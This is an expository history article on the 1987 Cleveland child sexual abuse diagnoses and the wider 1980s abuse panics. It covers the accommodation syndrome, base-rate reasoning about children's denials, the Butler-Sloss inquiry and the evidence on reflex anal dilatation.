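# The 1987 Cleveland child abuse crisis and the ritual abuse panics of the 1980s and 1990s

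## How child sexual abuse came to be looked for in the 1980s

The Cleveland child abuse crisis was a dispute in north-east England in 1987 over whether two hospital paediatricians had correctly diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children. Social workers removed most of the children from their parents under emergency court orders, and most later went home. In the 1980s and early 1990s, prosecutors and social workers in North America, Britain and New Zealand also pursued allegations of ritual abuse, meaning the abuse of children by groups in ceremonies, sometimes with devil worship. Most of those allegations proved unsupported. Many writers call the period a moral panic, which is public alarm about a group or practice that is out of proportion to the threat it poses. But adults do sexually abuse children, usually children they know, and until the late 1970s few doctors or social workers looked for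 it. Throughout the period, some innocent adults were accused and some abused children were left with their abusers.

### From battered children to incest

Doctors recognised the physical abuse of children before they recognised sexual abuse. In 1962 *The Battered Child Syndrome*, by the American paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and four colleagues, described young children whose parents or carers had seriously injured them. In 1975 the American physician Suzanne Sgroi called sexual abuse the last frontier in child abuse. She wrote that recognising it depended entirely on a willingness to consider the possibility, and she thought that the most highly trained clinicians were often the least willing.

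The women's movement created pressure to look for child sexual abuse and provided a model for understanding it. In 1974 Ann Burgess and Lynda Holmstrom described a "rape trauma syndrome", which helped clinics and courts understand why women who had been raped so often kept quiet. A year later they described something similar in children. In *The Child Sexual Abuse Accommodation Syndrome*, the Los Angeles psychiatrist Roland Summit (1983) counted more than thirty books on the subject published in under five years. He also cited a new survey of 930 women, in which 16% reported that a relative had molested them in childhood and 4.5% reported that a father or father figure had. If figures like those were even roughly right, every school and children's ward was already dealing with abused children without knowing it.

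### British social workers and the charge of acting too late

In Britain the pressure came mainly from children's deaths. The inquiry into the killing of Maria Colwell had made child protection social workers' first priority by the mid-1970s, according to Community Care's *Social work across the decades*. Ten years later, two London cases revived the criticism.

Jasmine Beckford was four when her stepfather starved and battered her to death in 1984. She had been in the care of Brent council for two and a half years (University of Edinburgh, *Jasmine Beckford dies*). An inquiry led by the barrister Louis Blom-Cooper reported in December 1985. It made 68 recommendations and criticised social workers for focusing on the family instead of the child and for being reluctant to use their legal powers (University of Edinburgh, *A Child in Trust published*). Brent sacked two of its social workers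 the next day. Blom-Cooper later said the panel thought only one of them might have deserved it (Community Care, *Naive, bungling, easily fobbed off, hoodwinked, browbeaten*).

Tyra Henry, aged 22 months, also died in 1984. She was in the care of Lambeth council but living with her father, who had already gravely injured her brother. The inquiry into her death concluded that the council's position as her legal parent had been "effectively forgotten", a finding quoted in the *Children in the care of Lambeth Council investigation report* by IICSA, the later national inquiry into child sexual abuse. The Henry inquiry did not report until 1987, probably too late to influence anyone in Cleveland that spring. But peers were asking about the case in July 1985 (Hansard, 1985), and the press had taken it up. The Spectator (1985) remarked that people who normally objected to social workers' powers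 were now attacking them for neglect.

The two inquiries changed how social workers weighed doubtful cases, although neither concerned sexual abuse. Leaving a child at home could end in a public inquiry and the social worker's dismissal, and the inquiries that everyone in the profession knew about involved children left at home.

Sexual abuse entered official policy at about the same time. In May 1986, in its response to the Beckford report, the government promised £300,000 over three years for training, particularly on sexual abuse (Hansard (1986)). In draft guidance that year, the health department told professionals that a child's statement of abuse "should be accepted as true until proved otherwise" (quoted in Therapeutic Care Journal's *The Cleveland Report*, a summary of the later inquiry). ChildLine, a free telephone helpline for children, also launched that year. The University of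 Edinburgh's *Cleveland CSA scandal* cites it as one sign that professionals were becoming aware of the problem. The guidance and ChildLine both dealt with children who had decided to speak, and neither told doctors or social workers what to do about a child who had said nothing.

### Why waiting for a complaint misses most cases

There was a good argument for actively looking for abuse. Sexual abuse usually happens with nobody else present. The child may be too young to describe it, or even to know that it is wrong, and may be frightened of the abuser or of what will happen to the family. Most abused children have no injury that a doctor can find. According to *Disclosure of Child Sexual Abuse* (London, Bruck and colleagues, 2005), a review by three psychologists and a lawyer, no psychological symptom is specific to sexual abuse either, so the child's own words are typically the central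 evidence.

A service that acts only on complaints will miss most abused children. In the surveys that London and colleagues reviewed, about 60–70% of adults who said they had been abused as children did not recall telling anyone at the time, and only 10–18% recalled that the authorities had heard of it. These figures depend on memory, but ten of the eleven surveys show the same pattern. One New Zealand study found a much higher rate of disclosure (87%), though it used a very broad definition of abuse.

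Researchers did not ask the adults in these surveys whether anyone had questioned them about abuse when they were children. The surveys therefore show how many people kept silent about their abuse as children, but not how many abused children deny it when an adult asks them directly.

### Summit's accommodation syndrome

Summit's 1983 paper dealt with both silence and denial, and it became one of the most influential in the field. He wanted to explain to clinicians and courts why a truthful child might behave like an unreliable witness. He described what he called the accommodation syndrome, which has five parts. The first two, secrecy and helplessness, make abuse possible. The abuse happens when the child is alone with an adult who forbids telling, and children have to obey the adults who look after them. The third is entrapment and accommodation, in which a child who cannot stop the abuse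 learns to live with it, often by taking the blame. The fourth is disclosure that is delayed, conflicted and unconvincing, perhaps blurted out after a family row years later. The fifth is retraction, when the child sees the family breaking up and takes the story back.

This is a humane and plausible explanation of why a child might act in this way, but it is thin evidence of how often children do. Summit relied on his consulting work and the endorsement of colleagues and victims, and presented no data of his own. His claim that no more than two or three children per thousand exaggerate or invent abuse rests on a personal communication from 1979. He added that men in treatment almost always admitted eventually that the child had told the truth, but a treatment programme for offenders is a poor sample for measuring how often accusations are false.

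Some prosecutors and expert witnesses soon offered the syndrome in court as proof of abuse. They argued that the child had delayed disclosure, denied the abuse or retracted the allegation, as abused children do, and so had been abused. In *Abuse of the Child Sexual Abuse Accommodation Syndrome* (1993), Summit called this absurd and described his original paper as "a clinical opinion, not a scientific instrument". He wished he had written "pattern" instead of "syndrome". He also insisted that words such as "detection" and "symptom" did not appear in the original, but the 1983 paper gives psychiatrists "a crucial role in early detection". The paper itself was partly responsible for the misuse, since it also claims that the more illogical and incredible a child's account of how the abuse began might seem to adults, the more likely it was to be true.

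This idea persisted until at least 2001, when an expert in an American trial, quoted by London and colleagues, agreed that he would find it suspicious if a child described everything fully at the first interview.

### Why a denial does not point to abuse

Four terms help explain what is wrong with the diagnostic use, and they come up again with the medical signs. Suppose 1,000 people are riding a tram, 50 of them without a ticket, and an inspector suspects everyone who looks away.

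- The **base rate** is the share of passengers without a ticket before anyone considers their behaviour: 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
- The **true-positive rate** is the share of ticketless passengers who show the sign. If 40 of the 50 look away, it is 80%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of paying passengers who show it anyway. If 190 of the 950 look away, it is 20%.
- The **likelihood ratio** is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 80/20 = 4. Looking away is four times as common among fare dodgers as among people who paid.

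Even with a ratio of 4, the inspector will be wrong about most of the people who look away, because so few passengers have no ticket. Of the 230 people who look away, only 40 have no ticket, about 17%. The odds that a passenger has no ticket start at 1 to 19, and looking away multiplies them by four, to 4 to 19. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would make a passenger who looks away less likely to be a fare dodger.

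For children, let the "sign" be a denial and the base rate be the share of the children examined who have in fact been abused. "Abused children often deny it" is then a statement about the true-positive rate alone. It leaves out the children who have not been abused, and they deny it nearly always, because nothing happened. Take 200 children, half of them abused, and suppose that 60% of the abused children and 95% of the others deny abuse when someone first asks. (The figures are invented, though the 60% is close to some real estimates below.)

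| Child's answer | Abused | Not abused | Share abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports abuse | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Denies abuse | 60 | 95 | 39% |

Most of the abused children deny it, as Summit would expect. Yet a denial lowers the chance of abuse from 50% to 39%, because abused children deny abuse less often than other children do (60% against 95%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.63). A denial could raise the chance only if abused children denied abuse more often than children who had not been abused. Thomas Lyon (2025) points out in *Expert Testimony in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* that if denials made abuse more likely, disclosures would have to make it less likely, which is absurd. The starting figure of 50% is an average of the 89% for children who disclose and the 39% for children who deny, weighted by how many give each answer. The two figures therefore cannot both be above 50%, and anyone who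 treats both "yes" and "no" as evidence of abuse is ignoring the child's answer.

A child who reports abuse and then retracts the statement may still be more likely to have been abused than a child who never reported any, but that is because of the first statement. The retraction is further evidence of abuse only if abused children retract more often than children whose first statement was false.

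Lyon, a law professor and psychologist at the University of Southern California, is one of the main defenders of the view that abused children often deny abuse. He disagrees with London and colleagues about how often. They found that in studies where the diagnosis of abuse was most certain, between 76% and 96% of children disclosed it when interviewed. Retraction rates were between 4% and 27%, and were lowest where the diagnosis was most certain. Lyon (2007) objected in *False Denials* that this is close to circular, since investigators usually class a case as certain because the child has disclosed. He instead looked at children with gonorrhoea, which in a child past infancy is very strong evidence of sexual contact whatever the child says. Across 16 studies of such children aged three and over, only 42% had given any history of abuse, and that figure includes some histories that came from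 adults.

Lyon's method is stronger, because his evidence of abuse does not depend on the child having told anyone. His figure is much less certain, because many of the studies are old and few record what the interviewers asked. London and colleagues also point out that very few abused children have a sexually transmitted infection, so the children in one of the studies he relies on may not be typical.

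If only 5% of abused children denied the abuse, a denial in the example above would cut the chance of abuse from 50% to 5%, and an interviewer would have little reason to continue. If 60% denied it, considerable suspicion would remain, and a second, careful interview might be reasonable. A denial does not add to the suspicion at either rate.

Some interviewers in the 1980s assumed that children who denied being abused were hiding it. London and colleagues quote a therapist's testimony in an American case decided in 1989, "I didn't believe any of those kids when they told me it didn't happen." That assumption made it easy to justify disclosure work. This was the use of repeated interviews or play sessions to help a child reveal abuse that the interviewer already suspected. Pressure may bring out true accounts from frightened children, but it can also lead children who were never abused to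 say yes. This raises the false-positive rate, so each "yes" obtained this way is weaker evidence of abuse.

### Removing a child in 1987

A suspicion was enough to take a child from home. The main instrument in England was the place of safety order under section 28 of the *Children and Young Persons Act 1969*, which Parliament replaced after Cleveland. Anyone could apply, but the applicant was usually a social worker. A single justice of the peace, normally a lay magistrate, had to be satisfied that the applicant had "reasonable cause to believe" that one of the grounds in the Act existed, for example that someone was ill-treating the child. The justice did not have to find that the abuse had happened. The justice could set any length up to 28 days, though social workers in Cleveland had generally regarded seven days as the norm. The police could also detain a child for up to eight days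 without going to a justice.

Parents had few ways to fight an order. They had no right to advance notice, and the Act required only that whoever detained the child inform them as soon as practicable afterwards. In Cleveland, according to the Therapeutic Care Journal, magistrates made all but one of the orders without the parents present. Section 28 allowed an application for release if the police had detained a child on their own authority, but not if the child was held under a justice's order. Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, the judge who led the Cleveland inquiry, pointed out in 1988 that an order gave no power to stop parents from seeing their child. She also considered it improper to use an order to gain time for disclosure work.

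The parents' real chance to be heard came next, when the council asked a juvenile court for an interim care order to keep the child longer. The court could refuse and send the child home. But the council did not have to apply until the first order was about to run out, so parents could wait up to four weeks for that hearing.

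## The 1987 diagnoses in Cleveland

### Higgs, Wyatt and the method from Leeds

Marietta Higgs started work as a consultant paediatrician at Middlesbrough General Hospital on 1 January 1987. She had qualified in Adelaide and worked in Newcastle since 1979, and the regional health authority hired her to look after newborn babies. Higgs asked whether she could take on child abuse work as well. Her employers wanted a timetable showing that she could still cover her main job, but according to the Therapeutic Care Journal, she never gave them one.

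In June 1986, Higgs heard a talk by the paediatrician Jane Wynne at a conference in Leeds. Wynne and her colleague Chris Hobbs believed that the anal abuse of very young children was common and that doctors could recognise it from physical signs. One of these was reflex anal dilatation (RAD), the opening of the anus when a doctor gently parts the buttocks. Hobbs and Wynne described their findings in *The Lancet* that year. *Children, Sexual Abuse and the Emotions of the Community Health Practitioner*, a history of how family doctors and health visitors responded to abuse, recounts that critical letters followed, some proposing other explanations and asking for more research. Higgs did not consider the technique controversial.

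In Middlesbrough, Higgs sent the first few children she diagnosed to Wynne for a second opinion. Wynne agreed every time, and Higgs continued with growing confidence. This was a weaker check than it seemed, because two doctors who interpret a sign the same way can confirm that it is present and still both be wrong about what it means.

Geoffrey Wyatt had been a consultant paediatrician in the district since 1983. He was senior to Higgs and the colleague best placed to question her method, but he had little experience of sexual abuse, deferred to her on it and adopted the method himself. He made his first diagnosis in April, in a child who was failing to thrive. Butler-Sloss later found that he read none of the medical literature on sexual abuse until late in the crisis.

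### The admissions of May and June

There was one diagnosis in February, and the numbers grew over the next two months. In April Higgs diagnosed abuse in two foster children for the second time. She had made the first diagnosis before they moved to Cleveland, and she had also seen them three times without diagnosing anything. Suspicion now fell on the foster home. A planning meeting on 3 May decided to have every child who had stayed there in the past year examined. It did not test the medical evidence. The foster parents were also childminders, and the family doctors of the children they minded found no signs of abuse.

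Over the May bank holiday weekend, the hospital admitted 23 children. Its wards were short of staff and already full of children with chest infections. Two more waves of admissions followed, in late May and mid-June. Many of the new patients were healthy, and the wards had no means of looking after so many of them. Nurses did not know whether parents could visit or take their children home, and they complained that the consultants woke children at night to examine them. Higgs asked for better facilities. Wyatt believed the wards could be extended very quickly, a belief that Butler-Sloss thought showed a lack of common sense. The council ran short of foster homes, and at the end of June a teaching centre in the hospital grounds became a "resource centre" for the children.

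Social workers brought some of the children to the two doctors because of an allegation or a suspicion, and family doctors and health visitors referred others. Some had come to an outpatient clinic with an ordinary medical complaint, and nobody had suspected abuse until the consultant examined them. Butler-Sloss (1993), in *From Cleveland to Orkney*, recalled that very few of the children had complained of abuse themselves, and that many went into hospital or care after Friday afternoon clinics.

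### Parents, Parliament and the courts

After the June admissions, a local clergyman, Michael Wright, formed a support group for the parents, some of whom marched from the hospital to the local newspaper's offices. Stuart Bell, the Labour MP for Middlesbrough, first heard about the cases on 19 June and raised them in the Commons ten days later. According to Hansard (1987), he said 204 children had been taken into care since May, which is more than the two doctors examined in the whole period. He said that Higgs and Susan Richardson, the council's child abuse consultant, had "colluded and conspired" to keep the police out. He also gave four dates on which, he said, Higgs and social services had refused requests for a police surgeon.

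The Conservative MP Tim Devlin went further and compared social services to the SS. Roland Boyes, a Labour MP who had been an assistant director of social services, was shocked by the tone and told the House that one girl under five in Cleveland had gonorrhoea. Hansard (1987) reports that when the health minister, Tony Newton, announced a statutory inquiry on 9 July, Clare Short warned that the press would attack any authority that tried to find more cases, and that abusers would benefit.

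Butler-Sloss later examined Bell's claims in detail in her inquiry and concluded that he had overstated the case, because some of the diagnoses were corroborated and social workers had begun using place of safety orders automatically only late in the crisis. She found no evidence for his charge that social services were building an empire, but she did find that the police had been obstructed, as he had said. Bell refused to withdraw most of the allegations that she considered false.

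By then the regional health authority had set up a panel of outside consultants to give second opinions and had barred Higgs and Wyatt from making further examinations unless a parent or a court agreed. Butler-Sloss thought the crisis ended only because other people made such arrangements.

The legal cases took much longer to resolve. The juvenile court normally sat three days a week, but the rush of contested cases increased this to between 14 and 17 sessions. An interim care order lasted up to 28 days, but Rains (1991) notes in *Protecting Children* that the council could apply for more, with no legal limit on the number. To relieve the juvenile court, lawyers moved many of the cases into wardship, in which the High Court takes control of the child and puts the child's welfare first.

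Sixty-seven children became wards of court. The High Court kept 40 of them as wards, and 53 of the 67 went home. At least 26 children therefore went home while still wards, so a return home often did not mean that the court had cleared the parents. Bell told the Commons in 1989 that the courts had preferred medical evidence that the children who went home had not been abused. Butler-Sloss gave a more mixed account, in which some children went home after the court dismissed all the proceedings, and others went home under supervision or on condition that they had further medical examinations.

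### How many children

Published accounts give several different totals, partly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 165 | Children whom Higgs and Wyatt examined between January and July 1987 |
| 121 | Children in whom they diagnosed sexual abuse, from 57 families (78 by Higgs, 43 by Wyatt) |
| 64 | Children among the 121 who were siblings of, or connected with, the others |
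| About 85 | Children removed by place of safety order (70% of the 121) |
| 125 | All diagnoses of sexual abuse that the inquiry counted |
| 98 | Children who had gone home by the end of the inquiry |
| 21 | Children in council care at that point |

Other doctors presumably diagnosed the four children who make up the difference between 121 and 125. Of the 125, 98 had gone home, or about 78%, although Bell and others have divided 98 by 121. The publisher's summary of *Child Sexual Abuse*, edited by Richardson and Bacon (2018), gives a total of 127 without explaining the extra two, who may come from a slightly longer period or a wider definition. According to the summary, all 127 left home because of the diagnosis, whereas Butler-Sloss wrote that most of the 121 did.

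Of the 121 children diagnosed, 64 were siblings and contacts. The remaining 57 match the number of families, which suggests that the doctors typically began with one child and went on to the others. More than half of the diagnoses therefore depended to some extent on an earlier one. Examining a brother or sister was sensible if the first diagnosis was right, but if it was wrong, the mistake could extend to the whole family.

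### From a physical sign to a removal

In extracts from her report published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Butler-Sloss writes that she had in general no reason to doubt Higgs's clinical observations. She criticised the conclusions Higgs drew from them, but accepted that Higgs examined children for sexual abuse only when she thought she had grounds to.

Higgs diagnosed sexual abuse by elimination, after ruling out the other causes she could think of. This method is reliable only if the doctor knows all the other causes, and in 1987 doctors knew little about how often such signs appeared in children who had not been abused. Butler-Sloss thought that physical signs alone could justify a "strong suspicion", whereas Higgs and Wyatt announced a "diagnosis".

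According to an official's note on the report, RAD was the sole physical sign in only 18 of the 121 cases, so the popular story that all the children were diagnosed on the basis of one test is wrong. But this figure compares RAD only with other physical signs, and Butler-Sloss still found that the doctors had given RAD too much weight.

The choice of word affected how social workers responded. They could look into a suspicion, talk to the school and the family doctor, and decide it was unfounded. A firm diagnosis from a hospital consultant was harder to question, and Higgs gave one without waiting for a social worker's assessment. She admitted the child and expected a social worker to obtain a place of safety order, as would have happened with a physical injury. She also believed that families with many social difficulties needed control, and that abusers were compulsive and would not stop.

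Richardson, who had taken up her post in July 1986, shared Higgs's belief that there was a great deal of hidden abuse and that they were finding it. She had written a clear account of how badly the department was coping with its existing cases and might have slowed the process, but she advised removing each child as soon as a doctor diagnosed abuse. Mike Bishop, the director of social services, then confirmed the practice in a memorandum, which in effect endorsed the diagnoses too.

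The department's out-of-hours staff had been more careful at first. They applied for an order only if the parents would not leave the child in hospital, and they asked for only seven days. The consultants pressed them to act without examining the circumstances, and eventually their own managers told them, in effect, to do what the consultants wanted. At the inquiry Richardson agreed that physical signs in an otherwise untroubled child from an apparently good home would leave the department with an inconclusive case. Butler-Sloss noted little trace of this view in Richardson's advice in 1987.

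Lawyers and magistrates also provided little check. The case conferences lacked proper legal advice, so the people deciding a child's future did not realise that the medical opinions might not stand up in care proceedings. Magistrates granted 174 place of safety orders from their homes at times when the courts were open. The orders outnumbered the diagnosed children, so the count must include repeat orders or other kinds of cases. A consultant's unequivocal diagnosis would easily have met the legal test of reasonable cause.

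Disclosure work could begin once a child was in hospital or foster care. Higgs considered it the "gold standard" and accepted the results without question. She believed that children needed time away from their parents before they could speak, and that brothers and sisters might be silenced if they stayed at home, so the interviews became a reason for removing children and keeping their parents away. She then took what the children said as confirmation of her diagnosis. But the diagnosis had prompted the interviews. The interviewers often assumed that there was something to disclose, and a child who said nothing could be considered "in denial". What children said under those conditions was not independent of the medical opinion.

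Few people in Cleveland had any training in interviewing the children, so the council had to bring in independent social workers. The expert witnesses at the inquiry agreed that interviewers should keep an open mind, ask open-ended questions and hold no more than two interviews. Most of the Cleveland interviews did not meet these standards.

Even so, some of the children's accounts may well have been true. *Seen but not heard* (Bacon, 2018) draws on a clinical psychologist's sessions with 40 of the children, aged 2 to 15. Some of them, especially the older ones, made clear disclosures. The chapter gives equal significance to younger children's less clear and sometimes bizarre remarks, which is much more doubtful because it is easy to fit an obscure remark to a diagnosis one already knows.

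The courts also appointed guardians ad litem to represent children's interests independently of the council and the parents. Some sat in on the council's planning meetings, and some thought they had a role in disclosure work, which Butler-Sloss considered entirely inappropriate.

By this stage the doctors would have accepted doubts from almost nobody. Both saw opposition as denial by people who could not face the existence of abuse, and Wyatt spoke of "managing the denial". They were partly right, because many people in 1987 did find sexual abuse hard to believe in. But explaining all criticism this way made every objection look like more evidence of the problem. Butler-Sloss wrote that the two doctors ignored or overlooked good advice even from Wynne, whose work had first persuaded Higgs.

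### The child diagnosed three times

The only child diagnosed in February was a six-year-old girl, who implicated her grandfather. She was diagnosed again in March, although she had had no contact with him since, and a third time in June, when she was living in foster care.

The signs may have meant recent abuse, in which case someone other than the grandfather must have abused her before the March examination, and by June someone may also have been abusing her in her foster home. The signs might instead last for months after abuse has stopped, in which case a doctor could not use them to judge whether a child was currently in danger at home. Or they might come and go in a child whom nobody is abusing, which would make them poor evidence of abuse. The last two explanations undermined the case for removing a child immediately on physical signs alone, and the doctors had reason to consider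 them by the end of March, before most of the 121 diagnoses.

They had another chance in April, with the two foster children, but again they responded to a repeated sign by suspecting a new set of adults and sending for more children. In *Doctor Abuse*, Daniels (1988) describes a similar case that Raine Roberts, a Manchester police surgeon, told the inquiry about. Roberts had found RAD in a child 15 months after the alleged abuse. She argued that either the sign was unreliable or abuse had continued in two successive foster placements. Daniels was defending Roberts against Butler-Sloss's criticism that she was partisan, and complained that the report left this case out.

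The police concluded from the six-year-old's case that their instincts had been right all along. That conclusion also went too far. The recurrence of the signs was a good reason to distrust them, but the girl had also said something about her grandfather, and her statement needed investigating on its own merits. It later came to look highly unlikely that she had been abused, but her case was little evidence about the other children.

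### The police and their surgeon

The police were the most obvious outside check on the doctors, and they doubted the diagnoses from early on. The Independent reported that the senior police surgeon, Alistair Irvine, advised officers to "treat with caution" what Higgs and Wyatt told them. The advice was sound, but Butler-Sloss criticised Irvine almost as strongly as she did the paediatricians.

Butler-Sloss found that Irvine rejected out of hand signs that other doctors thought significant. He often implied that if his examination found nothing, the allegation was false. But a normal examination is poor evidence against an allegation, because most abused children have normal examinations. Higgs treated a positive finding as proof of abuse, and Irvine treated a negative one as close to proof of innocence, but the examination could not settle either question. Butler-Sloss thought that Irvine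 had "got out of his depth" and become emotionally involved. He should have told the police to get an independent medical opinion, but instead he encouraged them in their stand.

The police then largely withdrew from joint work with social services. They insisted that Irvine review Higgs's diagnoses, which could not reassure her or Richardson because his views were already well known. Social workers in turn refused to accept second examinations by police surgeons. A meeting on 28 May set out where the two sides disagreed, but the police did not explain exactly what their problems were or tell their own divisional commanders about the dispute. Home Office guidance from 1976 required officers to refer disputed decisions to the chief officer, but the officers concerned did not know it existed. Butler-Sloss wrote that the chief constable and the director of social services both failed to understand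 how deep the disagreement was.

The police had trouble getting statements from Higgs, and many of the children denied that anything had happened. Officers were used to investigating complaints from victims, and they resisted cases in which the only accuser was a doctor. Their resistance protected some innocent parents from prosecution, but it also made the police less likely to find evidence when a diagnosis was right.

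Some doctors at the same hospital also disagreed with Higgs when they examined her patients. On the evening of 24 June, two of them examined three children aged five, seven and ten, disputed her diagnosis and let all three go home, according to Bell's speech in Hansard (1989). A colleague who examined three girls in July did not agree with her either. In the early weeks, Higgs had sought second opinions from a doctor who had helped to devise the method, and she might have learned more from doctors less committed to it.

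### What removal did to children and parents

Butler-Sloss wrote that "some of those children suffered harm after they were removed from home", whatever had or had not happened to them before. She decided it would be wrong to make children give evidence, even in private. Instead, the Official Solicitor, who represents children in the higher courts, sent staff to talk to them. Of the 165 children examined, 51 were over eight, and 32 of those agreed to speak.

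Several children had suffered both from an abuser and from the people who were supposed to help them. *Why we must now start listening to the children* (Deer, 1988) describes a family of five children in which a 13-year-old told her mother that her father had abused her. Three of the others gave similar accounts, and the police prosecuted him. These children were clearly in danger, whether or not the disputed sign was reliable. Yet two of the girls said that Higgs had examined them without introducing herself or using their names, and that nobody told them what was happening. They did not see their mother for 28 days. Their eldest sister had begged her mother not to tell social workers, and had been promised that she would not go into care. She went into care anyway and felt bitterly deceived.

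Deer also reports that Wyatt examined a nine-year-old girl because her brother had mentioned that the children used to sleep in their "uncle's" bed. There was no evidence that the man had done anything wrong. Wyatt examined her several times, and she remembered that he shouted and that she was afraid of him. She said the police surgeons who examined her later neither shouted nor hurt her.

The parents of eleven families gave evidence to the inquiry. Some were grateful that the doctors had discovered abuse. Many complaints were about rushed examinations, some of them at night and without consent, and great difficulty in getting a second opinion. Social workers restricted or refused visits and did not tell parents that they could appeal. Butler-Sloss broadly upheld the criticisms of social services. She noted that parents were isolated and did not know what to do or where to turn.

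A father and an uncle killed themselves in prison, and another man under suspicion attempted suicide. Bell told the Commons in 1989 that there had been eight arrests and four successful prosecutions. In two other cases the prosecution dropped the charges because RAD was the only evidence. Bell also said that when a group of consultants publicly defended the diagnoses that February, some of the children asked their parents if they would have to go back to hospital, and some were afraid to return to school in case someone took them away. By then, 13 families with 25 children had started legal action or were about to.

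### What the inquiry decided and what it left open

Butler-Sloss sat with three assessors: a professor of child health, a director of social services and a retired chief constable. They heard evidence on 74 days between August 1987 and January 1988, and the government published the report on 6 July 1988.

Her main explanation was that the agencies did not understand one another's work or talk to each other, and that senior managers failed to notice the disagreements among their staff. She criticised Higgs and Wyatt for their certainty, for never reconsidering their practice as the numbers rose, and for causing unnecessary distress in many cases. But she thought blaming the crisis on Higgs alone would "distort reality". She gave Richardson a significant share of the responsibility for the breakdown with the police, and Irvine some of it.

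She also worried about the effect her report might have. Earlier inquiries had condemned social workers for acting too late, and she hoped that professionals would not now "stand back and hesitate to act to protect the children".

The regional health authority had already decided in January 1988 not to dismiss either consultant. Alcock (1988) reported in *Cleveland child abuse scandal* that Higgs was moving to a post in Newcastle and that Wyatt would return to his old job with new duties. Wyatt was also reprimanded and banned from child sexual abuse cases.

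Butler-Sloss did not decide how many of the children had been abused. Her terms of reference were to examine the "arrangements for dealing with suspected cases" (Hansard, 1987), and the courts were hearing the individual cases at the same time. According to the official's note on her findings, she made no finding on whether abuse had occurred. She did write that abuse of some children had come to light, and according to the Therapeutic Care Journal's summary, she accepted that the two doctors were not always wrong. Later estimates of the number of children abused vary widely.

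Many accounts nevertheless attribute a verdict on the diagnoses to the inquiry. UnHerd, for example, says it concluded that most of them were incorrect. In 1988, before the report was published, some newspapers made the opposite mistake and suggested that it had vindicated the paediatricians. John Moore, the social services secretary, sent Margaret Thatcher extracts from the report to show that the newspapers were wrong.

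The government's statement to Parliament encouraged both readings. Thatcher asked for the first draft to express regret to "the innocent parents", and the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, wanted it to bring out the horrors of a false diagnosis. The final version, in Hansard (1988), refers to the shattering effect on "those parents who were innocent". It also says that "many children received the protection they needed", a clause that was not in the draft. Both claims were probably true, but Butler-Sloss had not given ministers a figure for either group.

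## What the physical signs could and could not show

In 1987 nobody had properly measured how often the signs that Higgs and Wyatt relied on appear in children who have not been abused. Several later studies have found reflex anal dilatation in anywhere from none to almost half of such children, depending largely on the method of examination. The sign is useful evidence of abuse in some children and very poor evidence in others, and the Cleveland doctors saw children of both kinds.

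### What the Leeds paediatricians reported

Two rings of muscle close the anus, an outer one under voluntary control and an inner one that is not. To look for RAD, a doctor usually lays the child on the left side, gently parts the buttocks and watches, without inserting a finger or an instrument. Hobbs and Wright (2014), in *Anal signs of child sexual abuse*, define the sign as a relaxation of both muscles, so that the anus opens while the doctor is looking. The opening can take time, and doctors at the Leeds clinic where Hobbs worked kept the buttocks apart for 30 seconds. An anus that is slack or open at the start and stays that way is a different finding.

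In their 1986 paper in *The Lancet*, Hobbs and Wynne described 35 children in whom the appearance or behaviour of the anus had led them to suspect anal abuse. An abuser had confessed in five cases, and in 13 the child had given an account that suggested abuse. About 42% of the children showed reflex anal dilatation (RAD), which Hobbs and Wynne wrote that they had not seen in normal children.

The confessions suggest that some of these children had been abused. But the 42% figure does not show how well RAD identifies abused children, because children were included on the basis of abnormal anal findings. The remark about normal children was only a clinical impression. The paper had no comparison group, and paediatricians rarely have reason to part a healthy child's buttocks for half a minute.

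The second Leeds paper, *Sexual abuse of English boys and girls* (Hobbs and Wynne, 1989), was much larger. It covered two years of referrals, 608 of them for suspected sexual abuse. Hobbs and Wynne classed 337 of these children as confirmed or probable cases. Of the 337, 42% had at least one anal finding, rising to 60% among the 115 aged five or under. The findings were generally absent in children the team judged not to have been abused. Hobbs and Wynne thought this supported the idea that abuse caused the signs, but said more research was needed.

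The comparison was not a fair test, because the medical examination was part of the assessment that decided which children had been abused. A child with several anal signs was therefore more likely to be counted among the 337, and some difference between the groups would have appeared even if the signs were unrelated to abuse. It is also odd that 42% of the children had anal findings when only 30% of the abuse involved anal penetration. Some children may not have described all of the abuse, or many of the findings may have had other causes.

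Higgs diagnosed abuse by ruling out other causes of the signs, but doctors were still discovering those causes. Constipation is common, yet Clayden's paper on reflex anal dilatation (RAD) in children with severe chronic constipation did not appear until 1988. In the same year, other doctors described anal signs in haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a rare and serious illness that damages the kidneys. A warning about myotonic dystrophy, a rare inherited muscle disease, followed in 1992.

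The government's Standing Medical Advisory Committee considered the diagnosis of sexual abuse alongside the Cleveland inquiry and published its advice with the inquiry's report in July 1988. When Tim Devlin asked the government to commission a study of how reliable RAD was, Newton quoted the committee's view that no physical sign was at that time "uniquely diagnostic" of sexual abuse, according to Hansard. A year later another health minister, David Mellor, confirmed that this included RAD (Hansard, 1989). The advice ruled out treating RAD as proof but did not settle how much weight a doctor should give it, because a sign can have some false positives and still be good evidence.

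### How often the sign appears without abuse

The best-known figure comes from a 1989 study by the American paediatrician John McCann and three colleagues. They examined prepubertal children selected because there was no reason to suspect abuse, and the anus opened to some extent in 49% of them. The study influenced practice, especially in North America, and at first sight it seems to refute the case for RAD as a sign of abuse.

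McCann's team examined the children for up to eight minutes in the knee-chest position (kneeling with the chest down and the buttocks raised), which British doctors rarely use. The opening was wider than 20 mm in only 1.2% of the children. The 49% is therefore not the false-positive rate of a 30-second examination with the child lying on one side, and the 1.2% applies only if the doctor ignores smaller openings.

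Requiring a minimum width of 2 cm would remove most false positives, but probably most true positives as well. Leeds doctors later recorded the width of the opening in 27 children who alleged anal abuse, and it was more than 1 cm in only 14.

Bratlid, Myhre and Berntzen (2001), in *Perianal anatomy in non-abused preschool children*, tested the effect of position. They invited 3,773 children, recruited 305 with an average age of about five and a half, and examined them lying on the left side and in the knee-chest position for roughly 30 seconds each. According to figures later extracted by the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health in *The Physical Signs of Child Sexual Abuse* (2011), two of 305 children (0.7%) showed dilatation when lying on the left side and 13 of 276 (4.7%) in the knee-chest position, so changing the position alone made the sign about seven times as common.

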